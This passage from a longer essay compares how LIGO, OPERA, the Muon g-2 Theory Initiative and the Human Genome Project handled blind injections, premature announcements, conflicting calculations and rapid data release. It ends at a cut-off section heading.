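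The injectors had made mistakes of their own by using old software with an outdated model of the chirp and a wrong sign in the signal for one detector. The sign error had moved the apparent source to a different part of the sky, and the old model had made a neutron star and a black hole look like two black holes. During the analysis, some members had correctly worried that something was wrong because the signal fitted an older, cruder model better than the most advanced one.

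The argument about the background continued after the party. *Systematic errors in estimation of gravitational-wave candidate significance* (Capano, Dent and colleagues, 2016) tested the two approaches on simulated data. It used 14 experiments with different mixtures of noise and signals, each with 100,000 simulated observing runs. Participants used three algorithms to estimate how likely noise was to produce the strongest event in each run, first keeping the candidates in the background and then removing them. Only the organisers knew the exact probabilities.

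The two approaches agreed except on very rare events. Keeping the candidates usually gave a median estimate that matched the true probability, while removing them gave estimates whose mean was correct over many runs. Each side had a legitimate statistical argument, and simulation alone could not settle which property mattered more. Capano and colleagues advised keeping all the data when estimating the significance of a first detection, where a false claim would do the most harm.

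### September 2015

LIGO spent the next few years rebuilding its detectors. On 14 September 2015, four days before the first official observing run, another alert went out. In LIGO's *New Territory*, one member remembers assuming at once that someone had made an injection without flagging it. The colleague who seemed most likely to have done it denied it, so the member concluded that the blind injection team had run a test without warning anyone.

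Mike Landry, who had helped inject the Big Dog, told colleagues on a call within hours that no team was injecting secret test signals yet. They asked to see the secret channel anyway and found nothing in it. They also considered whether an angry colleague or former employee could have planted the signal. That person would have needed to fake matching signals at two distant sites and erase every trace, and a search of dozens of channels found no sign of tampering.

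The members then reused the Big Dog checklist, revived the detection committee and applied their earlier lessons about measuring the masses of merging objects. The discovery paper reported a false alarm rate of less than one in 203,000 years and a significance above 5.1 sigma. These figures were limits because no chance match in the time-shifted data was as strong as the signal, even though the analysts had included the signal's own data when estimating the background.

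Even with the statistics, members still disagreed about whether to wait. Some again argued against claiming a detection until they had seen a second merger, because they barely knew the new detectors. Others replied that one real signal in the first few days made further signals likely. A second signal, a probable one, arrived on 12 October and persuaded nearly everyone, and a third on 26 December was unmistakable.

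Checking and writing took five months. Bruce Allen, whose research group had first spotted the signal, describes some of the work in a review of *Gravity's Kiss*, Collins's book about the discovery (Allen, 2017). Allen says one rough calculation in the draft led to hundreds of emails and several conference calls over two months, whereas Collins had written that a few emails settled the matter in two days. Allen complains that Collins saw the messages and presentations but little of the work in laboratories and offices, which is a fair warning about relying on a single observer, even one with Collins's access.

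The collaborations also kept the result secret until a journal had accepted it. Members had voted on which journal to use just before the run began, according to Physics Today's *How gravitational waves went from a whisper to a shout*, so they did not have to argue about it after making a discovery. Collins called the secrecy a deception that served the collaboration's power. Allen rejects this, though he disagreed with part of the policy. As a member of the detection committee, he had wanted the paper to mention the December signal. He argues that Collins could be satisfied within weeks because Collins did not have to sign the paper. LIGO and Virgo announced the discovery on 11 February 2016, in a paper whose title began with "Observation".

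### Shared data and open data

LIGO and Virgo made these decisions together. Since 2007 they have had an agreement to pool their data, analyse them jointly and publish under both names. Virgo adds a third detector, which helps to locate a source in the sky, and the agreement removes any reason to race for the first detection. It also means that Virgo cannot act as an independent check on LIGO the way CMS does for ATLAS.

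Open data have partly filled that gap. LIGO used to reserve its data for members, but it released the data around the 2015 signal with the discovery paper and now publishes whole observing runs after a delay. Since 2019 LIGO and Virgo have sent public alerts within minutes of a likely signal. In 2017 a group of outsiders used the same data as LIGO's members to argue that the noise in the two LIGO detectors was correlated, which would undermine the time slides and cast doubt on the discovery. *A Response to “On the time lags of the LIGO signals”*, a LIGO scientist's reply on a physicist's blog, disputed their analysis in detail, and the discovery stood.

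The public data later exposed a lapse in LIGO's records. In *GW070605*, Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026) searched the old runs with modern software and found what looked like two neutron stars merging on 5 June 2007, eight years before the accepted first detection. The software estimated that noise would produce such a signal less than once in a billion years. The team then found an artificial signal with the same timing and properties in the channel that moves one of Livingston's mirrors. Someone had made an injection that was missing from LIGO's public list of injections. The statistics had correctly ruled out chance, but they could not rule out an injection.

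### OPERA's early neutrinos

OPERA, a collaboration of about 170 physicists, ran a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy that recorded neutrinos produced at CERN, 730 kilometres away. Light covers that distance in about 2.4 milliseconds. In September 2011 OPERA reported that the neutrinos had arrived about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have, a lead of 18 metres. The significance was about six sigma. If the result was right, Einstein's theory of relativity was wrong or incomplete.

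OPERA's members disagreed about whether to announce the result. Some wanted to keep checking for errors in private, while others thought outside groups should have a chance to study it. Luca Stanco, who led the Padua group, was among several members who did not sign the first version of the paper. He considered the measurement too preliminary.

At first the result held up. Critics had suspected CERN's long neutrino pulses, which made it hard to match an arrival with a departure. In October CERN sent short, well-separated bunches for a week, and Science 2.0's *Superluminal neutrinos Opera spokesperson resigns* reports that OPERA still measured an early arrival. This ruled out the long pulses as the explanation, but OPERA was still using the same clock and cables.

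The main fault was a bad connection in the eight-kilometre optical fibre that carried the time signal from a GPS receiver on the surface to the master clock underground. In December OPERA's physicists found that the signal was taking 73 nanoseconds longer than when they had calibrated the fibre in 2006. The delay made the underground clock read early, so the neutrinos appeared to arrive early. The master clock also ran slightly fast, which offset part of the error. Reich, in *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down*, reports that together the two faults produced an error of around 60 nanoseconds, which was the whole effect.

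OPERA disclosed both faults in February 2012, before it knew how large their combined effect was. *OPERA's Timing Issue Confirmed?* (Strassler, 2012) explains how LVD, another detector in the same laboratory, helped to determine the size of the effect. Some muons from cosmic rays had passed through both detectors, and comparing the times each had recorded showed when OPERA's clock had shifted. In March, ICARUS, also at Gran Sasso, reported that its own neutrinos had travelled no faster than light. In May, new measurements by four experiments, including OPERA, gave the same result.

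By then OPERA had lost its leaders. At the end of March its collaboration board voted on motions of no confidence in the spokesperson, Antonio Ereditato, and the physics coordinator, Dario Autiero. According to Gizmodo's *Two leaders of faster than light neutrino team resign*, 16 of 29 group leaders voted against the two leaders. That matches the 55% that Stanco gave to Physics World, but removing them required two thirds. Both still resigned within days. The neutrino claim was probably not the only cause. *Have superluminal claims been put to rest?* (Commissariat, 2012) reports that Autiero said tensions within OPERA had always existed and the media attention had made them worse.

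Ereditato defended the decision to publish. OPERA had looked for an error for months without finding one, presented the result as a puzzle and asked other physicists to test it. Holding back a result because it contradicts theory would also be the kind of bias that blind analysis is supposed to prevent. And the process worked quickly, since within ten months OPERA had found its mistake, other experiments had repeated the measurement and the collaboration had corrected its paper.

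The case against OPERA's announcement is that it came too early. Strassler, a theoretical physicist, asked why OPERA had not done the decisive checks first. OPERA did not need to go public to get help with them. Its own members measured the fibre, and LVD, in the next hall, had muon data going back to 2007. Meanwhile, theorists had rushed out many papers to explain an effect that did not exist. OPERA could have asked LVD and a few timing experts for confidential help, although with 170 members and such a startling result, it might not have kept the secret for long.

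On balance, OPERA was right to share the result, but it should have remeasured every part of its timing system first. Asking for outside help is most useful once a team has finished the checks that only it can do.

### What LIGO paid for its rehearsal

LIGO's injections used up time and goodwill. The Equinox Event took 18 months, and hundreds of people later spent six months on the Big Dog, while outside astronomers used telescope time to look for a source that did not exist. Injections also gave cranks an argument. Slides from Collins's talk at Caltech quote a critic who cited the injection team as evidence that the 2015 discovery was a fraud.

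In return, members found the background problem, the software errors and the gaps in their methods for measuring masses while nothing was at stake. They also agreed for the first time on how much evidence would be enough. Kanner and Weinstein credit this with keeping the first days after the 2015 signal calm, when colleagues followed a procedure they already knew.

The rehearsal's effect on the decision itself is harder to judge. The 2015 signal was so clear that LIGO would probably have reached the right answer anyway. Allen notes that the black holes could have been twice as far away and still been detected with confidence. A fainter signal, nearer the Big Dog's 3.8 sigma, would have tested the procedures more severely, and the members who wanted to wait for a second event might have held out much longer.

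A blind injection would not have found OPERA's bad fibre connection. It tests whether analysts can recognise and judge a signal, and OPERA's analysts had correctly analysed their clock's readings. But such a rehearsal would have required OPERA to list the checks to complete before any announcement, and someone might have included the fibre connection.

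## The muon's magnetism: a theory group whose two methods gave different answers

For about twenty years, measurements of the muon's magnetism seemed to contradict the Standard Model. Unlike OPERA's faster-than-light neutrino result, which physicists traced to a bad fibre connection, this conflict disappeared without anyone finding a fault. Theorists changed how they calculated one term of the prediction, and they still don't know why the old and new methods disagree.

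A muon acts like a tiny bar magnet, and physicists describe the magnet's strength with a number called g. Paul Dirac's theory predicts that g is exactly 2. The true value is slightly larger because a muon keeps emitting and reabsorbing particles that exist only for an instant. Half of the excess, (g − 2)/2, is called the anomalous magnetic moment and is about 0.00116592. Every kind of particle can contribute to it, including undiscovered ones, so a firm mismatch between measurement and calculation would be evidence of new particles. *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon* (Hertzog and Hoferichter, 2025) states that heavy unknown particles would typically affect the muon about 43,000 times as much as the lighter electron.

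To measure the anomaly, experimenters store muons in a magnetic ring, where each muon's magnetic axis turns slightly faster than its direction of travel. If g were exactly 2, the two would turn together, so the difference in their rates gives the anomaly directly. Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State first found the hint of a conflict. Fermilab then reused Brookhaven's ring and published more precise results in 2021, 2023 and 2025.

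### Two ways to calculate one term

In the usual units of 10⁻¹¹, electromagnetism contributes 116,584,718.8 ± 0.2 to the anomaly and the weak force contributes 154.4 ± 0.4. Hadrons, which are particles made of quarks, contribute only about 7,000 but account for nearly all the uncertainty. Their largest effect is hadronic vacuum polarisation, in which a photon briefly turns into quarks and antiquarks and back. At low energies the force between quarks is too strong for the usual approximations to work.

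The data-driven method relies on collisions between electrons and positrons (the electron's antiparticle). When the two annihilate, the photon they produce can also turn into hadrons, and experiments can count how often it does. An equation links those counts to the muon:

a = (α²/3π²) ∫ R(s) K(s)/s ds

Here a is the hadronic vacuum polarisation term, α is the strength of electromagnetism, and s is the square of the collision energy. R(s) is the rate at which collisions produce hadrons, divided by the rate at which they produce pairs of muons. K(s) is a known function that falls roughly as 1/s, so doubling the energy cuts the weight K(s)/s about sixteenfold, and low energies matter most. *Review of hadronic vacuum polarization calculations via e+e− measurements* (Zhang, 2026) attributes about 73% of the term to collisions that produce two pions, the lightest hadrons. That is a little over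 5,000 units, so a 1% error in the two-pion rate would shift the prediction by about 50 units.

The lattice method doesn't need those collision rates. Theorists replace continuous space and time with a grid of points and use supercomputers to simulate quarks on it. They repeat the calculation with finer grids and larger volumes to work out what the answer would be without a grid. They still need a few measured inputs, such as the masses of some hadrons.

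### One number for the experimenters

Theorists and experimenters set up the Muon g-2 Theory Initiative in 2017 to agree on a single prediction. Without one, anybody could claim or deny a discovery by choosing which calculation to quote. Its steering committee has included people with competing interests. Michel Davier belongs to the BABAR experiment, one of the main sources of two-pion data, and to a group that combines such data. Thomas Teubner works in a rival group that combines the same data differently, and Laurent Lellouch belongs to the lattice group BMW (Budapest-Marseille-Wuppertal).

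The Initiative's first White Paper, *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aoyama, Asmussen and colleagues, 2020), predicted an anomaly of 116,591,810 ± 43, using the data-driven value for the main hadronic term, 6,931 ± 40. Six lattice groups had also produced complete results, but their average, 7,116 ± 184, was too uncertain to be much use, since it was consistent with both the data-driven value and the absence of new physics.

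The collision experiments already disagreed with one another. In the energy range that most experiments cover, BABAR's two-pion data contributed 3,701 ± 27 and those of KLOE, an Italian experiment, 3,606 ± 21, a difference of 2.8 sigma. The White Paper averaged the competing data combinations and added an uncertainty to cover the gap. *Muon g-2* (Keshavarzi, Nomura and colleagues, 2026) identifies this addition as the largest item in the prediction's error budget. It also points out that the addition came from comparing final totals, which can hide disagreements at particular energies.

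### A late calculation and a conflicting measurement

BMW posted a new lattice result after the White Paper's deadline and published it in April 2021, the month of Fermilab's first announcement. The result had an uncertainty of 0.8%, compared with 2.6% for the earlier lattice average, and largely removed the conflict with experiment. *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (2021) compared Fermilab's measurement with the data-driven prediction and, in a note, described lattice calculations as showing "promising improvements".

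Some physicists thought BMW had solved the puzzle and concluded that something must be wrong with the data-driven method, according to 4gravitons' *Why Solving the Muon Puzzle Doesn’t Solve the Puzzle* (2025). Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues (2026), in *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment*, write that BMW's calculation "overturned the theoretical consensus". On this view, the Initiative had endorsed the wrong number.

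The Initiative replied in its second White Paper, *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025), which says that lattice methods were not mature enough in 2020 and that BMW's result came too late. That is a good defence of the decision in 2020, when only one lattice group had reached the necessary precision and nobody had repeated its work. It is a weaker defence of waiting until 2025 to issue a new prediction. The Initiative posted a note on the state of the theory in August 2023, but for nearly five years the only official number was one that many lattice theorists doubted. An interim statement giving both values would have served experimenters better.

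In 2023 a new measurement conflicted with earlier data used in the data-driven method. CMD-3, an experiment at the VEPP-2000 collider in Novosibirsk, reported a two-pion contribution of 3,793 ± 30 in the same energy range, 5.1 sigma above KLOE and 2.8 sigma above its predecessor, CMD-2. The Initiative questioned the CMD-3 team at an online seminar and a second meeting, and found no reason to reject the result. *Updates from the 8th Plenary Workshop of the Muon g−2 Theory Initiative* (Wright, 2025) noted that the difference from CMD-2 still had no complete explanation.

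Aliberti and colleagues calculated what each experiment would imply if theorists relied on it for the two-pion contribution. The figures below use one of their three methods. The rest of the main hadronic term comes from 2020, and all other values are from 2025. The last column compares the figures with the final measured average, 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5.

| Two-pion data | Two-pion contribution | Implied prediction | Shortfall against measurement |
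|---|---|---|---|
| KLOE | 5,045 ± 52 | 116,591,819 | 252 |
| BABAR (2009) | 5,141 ± 38 | 116,591,915 | 156 |
| CMD-3 | 5,259 ± 42 | 116,592,033 | 38 |

KLOE's data alone would suggest new physics, while CMD-3's would suggest none.

### Declining to average

Physicists normally combine several measurements by giving the more precise ones more weight. Doing this with KLOE's 3,606 ± 21 and CMD-3's 3,793 ± 30 gives about 3,667 ± 17. This average has a smaller uncertainty than either measurement, but it is wrong if either experiment is right, because it lies 2.9 standard deviations above KLOE's result and 4.2 below CMD-3's, using each experiment's own uncertainty.

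In 2020 the Initiative had dealt with a smaller conflict, between the BABAR and KLOE results, by widening the uncertainty. This allowed the true value to lie anywhere between the two results, but did not allow for both being too low. In 2025 the Initiative declined to average the data. Aliberti and colleagues printed the conflicting results in a table, warned that they served only to illustrate the spread, and gave no data-driven total for the main hadronic term.

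They also declined to say which experiment was wrong, because they found no scientific grounds to disregard any of the data. One possible cause of the conflict was Phokhara, a program that BABAR, KLOE and another experiment, BESIII, use to simulate collisions. BABAR had found that Phokhara predicted about 25% too many extra photons close to the beams and left out events with a further photon. Davier's group suggested that KLOE and BESIII might therefore have greatly underestimated their uncertainties, whereas BABAR's looser selection of events protected its own result. KLOE and BESIII responded with tests in which different simulation programs agreed to within about 1%. The White Paper concluded that Phokhara's faults most likely did not explain the conflict. Because Davier co-chaired the steering committee, ruling against BABAR's rivals without strong evidence would have been awkward.

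The Initiative switched to lattice results for its official prediction. More than a dozen new lattice papers had appeared since 2020, and separate groups now agreed on nearly every part of the calculation. Their average for the main hadronic term was 7,132 ± 61, which raised the predicted anomaly to 116,592,033 ± 62.

| Prediction | Measured average | Gap | Combined uncertainty | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
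| 2020: 116,591,810 ± 43 | 2023: 116,592,059 ± 22 | 249 | 48 | 5.2 sigma |
| 2020: 116,591,810 ± 43 | 2025: 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5 | 261.5 | 45 | 5.8 sigma |
| 2025: 116,592,033 ± 62 | 2025: 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5 | 38.5 | 64 | 0.6 sigma |

The 2020 prediction and the 2023 measurement were far enough apart to count as a discovery by the usual convention. Better measurements would have strengthened the case if theorists had kept the old prediction. Instead, the prediction rose by 223, and the new value for the main hadronic term accounts for 201 of that. The remaining gap between prediction and measurement, 38.5, would be less than one sigma even with the smaller uncertainty of 2020, so the prediction's larger uncertainty had little to do with the agreement.

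The increase of 201 was also five times the uncertainty of 40 that the Initiative had given for that term in 2020. If the lattice value is right, the uncertainty in the first White Paper was much too small, but if it is wrong, the muon's measured magnetism may again point to new physics. Zhang, a member of BABAR, argues that physicists need to understand the difference between the two methods before they can say whether the muon shows any new physics. Even if the lattice value is right, the theoretical uncertainty is now about four times the experimental one, so a modest effect from unknown particles could still go undetected.

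### Rules for a group of rivals

The Initiative depends on competing groups that could easily publish their own predictions. It invited everyone who had attended its workshops or joined a working group, along with their collaborators, to sign the 2025 White Paper, and more than 200 people did.

It also set rules in advance for which results would count. An important paper had to be accepted by a journal by 22 May 2025 to enter the averages. The White Paper would describe unpublished papers if they were online by 22 April, but would not use their numbers. A deadline like this keeps the organisers from judging late results by whether they like the answer. It works less well if they can move it, and these dates had moved. The Muon g-2 Theory Initiative's *The next steps towards the 2nd WP* (2024) had proposed 16 October 2024 for both. In the same slides, the Initiative asked whether to require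 publication at all, and how to treat new results from analyses that were not blind.

The Initiative did meet one important deadline, posting its prediction on 28 May 2025, six days before Fermilab announced its final measurement. It did not change the prediction afterwards. This was only a partial safeguard, because Fermilab's earlier results had already shown roughly which prediction would agree with experiment.

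Blinding the lattice calculations helped with that problem. Lattice teams usually build the secret factor into their analysis code. The largest piece of the calculation comes from the lightest quarks at long distances. The White Paper used results from three groups for this piece, and all three worked blind. The White Paper encouraged every lattice group to work blind but did not require it. By then, Teubner's group had also introduced blinding for data-driven calculations, where analysts have to choose how to combine conflicting experimental results.

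The Initiative's most useful tool for finding the source of the disagreement was the "window", a quantity that covers only part of the calculation. Lattice theorists add up contributions from short, intermediate and long distances. A coarse grid mainly distorts the short distances, while random noise and the limited simulated volume cause the most trouble at long distances. RBC/UKQCD, another lattice group, proposed calculating the three ranges separately. Lattice groups could then compare the intermediate range, where their calculations were most reliable, without waiting for everyone to finish the rest. Analysts could calculate the same windows from collision data. In the older data, the intermediate range accounts for about 31% of the contribution from the lightest quarks, and long distances for about 61%.

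The comparison showed that the two methods disagreed within individual windows as well as in the total. For distances between 1.5 and 1.9 femtometres (a femtometre is roughly the size of a proton), the older collision data gave 937.5 ± 3.6, well below recent lattice values. Analysts then replaced the two-pion data between 0.33 and 1.2 GeV with CMD-3's alone, and the discrepancy disappeared. The exercise deliberately ignored every other experiment in that range, so it does not prove CMD-3 right. But it narrowed the dispute to one kind of low-energy collision, which experimenters could measure again.

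### New measurements in 2026

Years after BABAR stopped taking data, its members analyzed the full data set with a new method. Their 2009 analysis had used about half the data and relied on the detector's particle identification to tell pions from muons. The new one used the angles at which the particles emerged, which differ between pions and muons. *A New Precise Measurement of the e+e−→π+π−(γ) Cross Section* (Lees, Poireau and colleagues, 2026) describes how three people hid six correction factors from the rest of the team. The team uncovered the muon result first and checked it against theory, which predicts it very precisely. They looked at the pion result only after the muon result had passed this check.

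The preliminary result came out in 2025 and agreed very well with BABAR's 2009 measurement. The team then changed how it fitted the data, because the preliminary result had depended too heavily on an assumption about pions in the simulation. The team hid the numbers again before finishing the analysis. The final result, published in November 2026, is about 2% higher than the 2009 one at the energies that matter most. It is 1.4 sigma above BABAR's 2009 value and 0.9 sigma below CMD-3's. Lees and colleagues also found it inconsistent with the results from KLOE (4.2 sigma) and BESIII (3.0 sigma).

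Hiding the numbers a second time kept the team from steering towards a particular value while making the changes. But the team still knew the 2025 result and how it compared with other experiments' results. The change also had a clear technical reason, and without it the team would have had to increase the uncertainty considerably.

The new measurement strengthens the case for CMD-3 and the lattice. By a rough estimate, using it in place of BABAR's 2009 result would reduce the shortfall from 156 to about 30. BABAR's recommended combination of its old and new results would leave a shortfall of about 110, with an uncertainty of about 50, which is not enough to claim new physics but can't be dismissed. Keshavarzi and colleagues report that preliminary results from SND, another experiment at VEPP-2000, have also moved up towards CMD-3. Beltran, Conigli and colleagues calculated a smaller, related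 term in *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD* (2026). They found a 4.6-sigma conflict with collision data that exclude CMD-3, so the two methods disagree about this term as well.

Some of the rivals now work together. Davier, Zhang and their colleague Bogdan Malaescu, all members of BABAR and specialists in the data-driven method, have joined BMW in a calculation that combines lattice results with collision data. The first version, *Hybrid calculation of hadronic vacuum polarization in muon g-2 to 0.48%* (2024), agreed with the measured anomaly and called this a validation of the Standard Model "to 11 digits". Stokes and colleagues have since reduced the uncertainty to 0.45%. Because the calculation uses both methods, it is not a fully independent check on either.

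MUonE, a planned experiment at CERN, could provide such a check. Physicists would fire muons at electrons in thin targets and calculate the hadronic term from how the particles scatter, without using two-pion data or lattice calculations. The full experiment would not start taking data until after 2030.

At its workshop in August 2026, the Muon g-2 Theory Initiative (2026) set a target of publishing a third White Paper in three to four years. It plans focus groups on blinding standards and on how experimenters estimate systematic errors, and online seminars to examine new results. It is also considering updating some of the 2025 averages in a journal issue linked to its 2027 workshop in London, so that experimenters would not have to wait another five years for new official numbers.

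## The Human Genome Project: fast data release and the contest with Celera

The main funders of the Human Genome Project could withhold money from laboratories, and they used that power to make laboratories in six countries give away their data before publishing. The Muon g-2 Theory Initiative had no such power over rival groups that ignored its deadlines.

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a 15-year, $3 billion effort to read the roughly 3.2 billion chemical letters (A, C, G and T) of human DNA. John Sulston ran its British sequencing laboratory, the Sanger Centre near Cambridge. In *The Common Thread*, Sulston (2002) counts twenty centres by 2000: twelve in the United States, three in Germany, two in Japan and one each in Britain, France and China. Scientists and funders met at strategy meetings rather than through a collaboration board, and the largest funders had the most influence.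 *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) reports that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90% of the human sequencing.

### A rule from worm research

Before working on the human genome, Sulston and Robert Waterston of Washington University in St. Louis worked together on the genome of a tiny worm. Worm biologists shared results early to catch errors and avoid repeating each other's work. By about the end of 1994, the two laboratories were posting even unfinished sequence online.

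Human geneticists were more secretive. Finding a disease gene could take ten years, and a rival who saw the data might find it first. UCSC Genomics Institute's *The broken promise that undermines human genome research* quotes the biologist David Haussler, who recalls that a successful investigator "held onto their own data as long as they could". The project's American funders let researchers keep their data for six months before releasing it.

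In February 1996 the Wellcome Trust invited about 50 scientists and administrators to Bermuda. Sulston and Waterston proposed that large centres automatically release every assembled stretch of more than 1,000 letters, "preferably daily", and send finished sequence to public databases at once. These proposals became the Bermuda Principles. The 24-hour deadline that people now associate with them came in April 1997, when the NIH's genome institute, the NHGRI, told its large-scale sequencing grantees to release stretches of 2,000 letters or more within a day (NHGRI, 2003).

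Many of the objections were about quality. One delegate in Bermuda said people were uncomfortable "baring their soul on a nightly basis", because everyone would see their mistakes. Maynard Olson, a leading American geneticist, boycotted the meeting and later said a laboratory head needed more than 24 hours to tell whether a machine was running properly. Craig Venter and Mark Adams, of a non-profit institute in Maryland, argued in *Science* against imposing nightly release on every laboratory. Sulston and Waterston answered that the nightly data were preliminary, and that other scientists could use them at their own risk or ignore them.

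The delegates approved the principles by a show of hands, each voting as an individual. According to the official accounts, the vote was unanimous. Francis Collins, who headed the NIH's genome programme, wrote "endorsed unanimously" in one part of his notes and "I think we agreed" in another. Olson doubts that even a majority supported the principles, though he was not in the room.

### Why scientists gave up their head start

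The rule applied to everyone, so nobody gave up an advantage that a competitor kept. Smaller groups had a particular reason to like it, because the biggest centres could no longer withhold their sequence while they searched it for interesting genes.

Releasing data also let a centre claim more of the genome. Centres registered the regions they planned to sequence, and from 1997 each could claim only about three times as much as it had released the year before. A centre that held back its data would therefore lose regions to centres that released theirs.

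Opposition to patents united the delegates. Companies were applying for patents on fragments of genes whose function nobody knew, and many scientists feared they would need permission to study them. Making a sequence public makes it much harder for anyone to patent it as a new discovery. Some drug companies also favored public release, and Merck had already paid Waterston's laboratory to put thousands of gene fragments in a public database within 48 hours.

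The scientists who produced the sequence could still earn credit by analysing it in journal papers, but initially they had no guarantee that they would publish first. In December 2000 the NHGRI gave them some protection, but only for unpublished reads from whole-genome projects. Outsiders could use these reads for any purpose except publishing a complete assembly or other large-scale analysis before the producers did.

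The rule was also easier to accept because nobody followed it exactly. A month before the Bermuda meeting, the Sanger Centre was releasing its data weekly, and in 1997 some centres were still releasing theirs every three months. Maxson Jones and colleagues call daily release partly "aspirational" and think this flexibility helped the principles survive.

### Enforcement by funders

The Wellcome Trust made the principles a condition of its human sequencing grants in 1996. That April, the NIH also wrote rapid release into its grants. It told grantees that raw sequence was unsuitable for patenting and that it would monitor their patent filings. It couldn't forbid patents, because American law gives universities the first right to patent what they invent with federal money. The US Department of Energy, which had its own sequencing programme, complied without a formal policy. Aristides Patrinos,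 who ran that programme, had doubts about nightly release but recalled that the NIH "could have very easily ignored us".

Germany's rules conflicted most openly with the principles. Its research ministry had promised eight drug and chemical companies early access to the data. A laboratory could keep its results confidential for up to six months, and the companies then had three months of privileged access. The ministry was reasonably concerned about patents. In the United States an inventor could apply for a patent up to a year after publishing, but many other countries, including Germany, offered no such grace period. Immediate release therefore put German patents at greater risk than American ones.

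In March 1997 Francis Collins and Patrinos wrote to the ministry that if the restrictions continued, the German programme was by definition not participating in the Human Genome Project. André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing groups, threatened to refuse a grant of nearly 20 million marks (about $12 million) unless he could publish his data immediately. The ministry informally suspended the companies' access that month and by early 1998 had formally exempted the sequencing groups. The ministry later told Maxson Jones and colleagues that it could not trace a single patent to the policy.

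Japan's science agency collected finished sequence every three months and spent up to three more months checking it. After a warning letter in 1998, it let its scientists release data directly under what one of them called a "non-written agreement". France's national centre released its own human sequence promptly but could not promise to do the same in collaborations with other laboratories. China joined in 1999 on the condition that it accept daily release.

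These threats worked because the NIH and the Wellcome Trust could have sequenced the whole genome without the other countries. A funder that paid for a tenth of the work would have been much less successful. The two funders also settled for compliance in practice, so German and Japanese officials could exempt a few laboratories without abandoning their national policies. That was probably easier than admitting the policies were wrong.

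### Two ways to put a genome together

A sequencing machine of the 1990s could read only about 500 letters at a time. *Beyond the Human Genome Project* compares assembling a genome from such short reads to a jigsaw puzzle, in which two reads fit together if the end of one matches the beginning of the other. The public project made the puzzle smaller by drawing a map first:

1. Biologists cut the genome into pieces, which *Challenges, Solutions, and Quality Metrics of Personal Genome Assembly* puts at about 150,000 letters each, and grew copies of them in bacteria.
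2. They worked out which pieces overlapped and where each belonged on the chromosomes.
3. They chose a set of pieces that covered the genome and shared them out among the centres.
4. Each centre shredded one piece at a time, read the fragments and used a computer to reassemble that piece.
5. The project joined the pieces in the order given by the map.

The alternative, whole-genome shotgun sequencing, skips the months or years of mapping. Biologists shred the entire genome at once, and a computer works out how the fragments fit together. Reading 3.2 billion letters five times over, 500 letters at a time, takes about 32 million reads. Venter's institute had used the method in 1995 to sequence a bacterium, but the human genome is far larger, and roughly half of it consists of sequences that occur in more than one place.

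Repeats can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Take this very short genome, with spaces added to make the repeats visible:

AA GATTA CC GATTA TG GATTA GT

Suppose a machine reads four letters at a time. The repeat GATTA has five letters, so no read can reach from one side of it to the other. Reading from every possible starting point gives 20 reads: AAGA, AGAT, GATT and so on. Now exchange the CC and the TG:

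AA GATTA TG GATTA CC GATTA GT

This genome produces exactly the same 20 reads, so a computer that has only the reads cannot tell which order is correct.

A map solves the problem. If biologists had first cut the original genome into two overlapping pieces, AAGATTACCGATTA and GATTATGGATTAGT, the CC would be in one piece and the TG in the other, and the map would show which piece came first. Supporters of the shotgun method instead proposed reading both ends of longer fragments of known length. An 11-letter fragment that begins with AAGA ends with CCGA in the first genome and TGGA in the second. This works if enough of the fragments are longer than the repeats.

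In *Life Will Never Be the Same*, Strivens (2000) reported from a May 2000 meeting that, two years into the race, there was still significant debate among scientists over whether the method would work for genomes as large as the human one.

### Celera enters

On 8 May 1998 word spread that Venter had private backing for a company that would sequence the human genome in three years. The backer, Perkin-Elmer, made sequencing machines. The company, later named Celera Genomics, planned to use the whole-genome shotgun method, sell subscriptions to its database and patent a limited number of genes. It promised to release its data every three months. When critics called this too slow, Venter replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never", according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*.

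Celera's founding was partly a case of fragmentation. Venter had attended the Bermuda meeting and had long disagreed with the public project's methods. Adams, who joined him at Celera, had held an NIH grant for pilot sequencing. But Venter also saw a chance to make money, and a different rule on data release would not have removed that motive.

Some Americans now asked why taxpayers should pay for a genome that a company would produce anyway. Venter suggested that the public scientists sequence the mouse instead. At a congressional hearing in June 1998, Francis Collins replied that Celera's promise to release data was not binding and that its shareholders might change their minds. The Bermuda rule on fast data release, which had divided scientists in 1996, became one of the main arguments for continuing the public project. Waterston later doubted that the agreement would have had the same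 impact without Celera.

Celera's arrival also changed the order of work. In February 1999 the five largest centres, known as the G5 (four American centres and the Sanger Centre), met in Houston. Francis Collins proposed that they produce a "working draft", with gaps and errors, by spring 2000. Waterston objected that the existing plan was working. The project had already finished about 15% of the genome and would finish about half by the end of 2000. Sulston knew that many of his colleagues agreed with Waterston, but he supported the draft because it would help biologists sooner and put the sequence itself beyond the reach of patents. Waterston eventually agreed, and by the end of the day Sulston was dividing up the chromosomes.

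The NIH then awarded $81.6 million to three centres: $34.9 million to Eric Lander's centre at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, $33.3 million to Waterston's and $13.4 million to one in Houston. Five other American centres that had taken part in the pilot programme got nothing in that round. Researchers in Germany, Japan and France learned of the new deadline only when the leaders announced it. Rosenthal, who had risked his career in Germany to defend the Bermuda Principles, told *Science* that the announcement gave the impression his group was "not needed".

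Francis Collins apologised at a strategy meeting that May but kept the plan. Groups from the smaller countries won recognition of their claims to parts of certain chromosomes, provided they kept up. From then on, the G5 reported their output to one another every Friday. The leaders had a good argument for concentrating the work, since Congress might have ended the project if Celera had finished far ahead, but a much weaker excuse for not consulting their partners, whom they had met regularly since 1996 and could have phoned within a day.

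How much time the race saved is unclear. Sulston thinks Celera made little or no difference to when the project finished, although it did lead to the draft of 2000. The project moved its target from 2005 to 2003 after Celera's announcement, which suggests Celera had some effect. But Sulston and Waterston had argued years earlier that the work could be done before 2005. Perkin-Elmer profited either way, because the public centres bought the same new machines as Celera, at $300,000 each.

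### The merger talks

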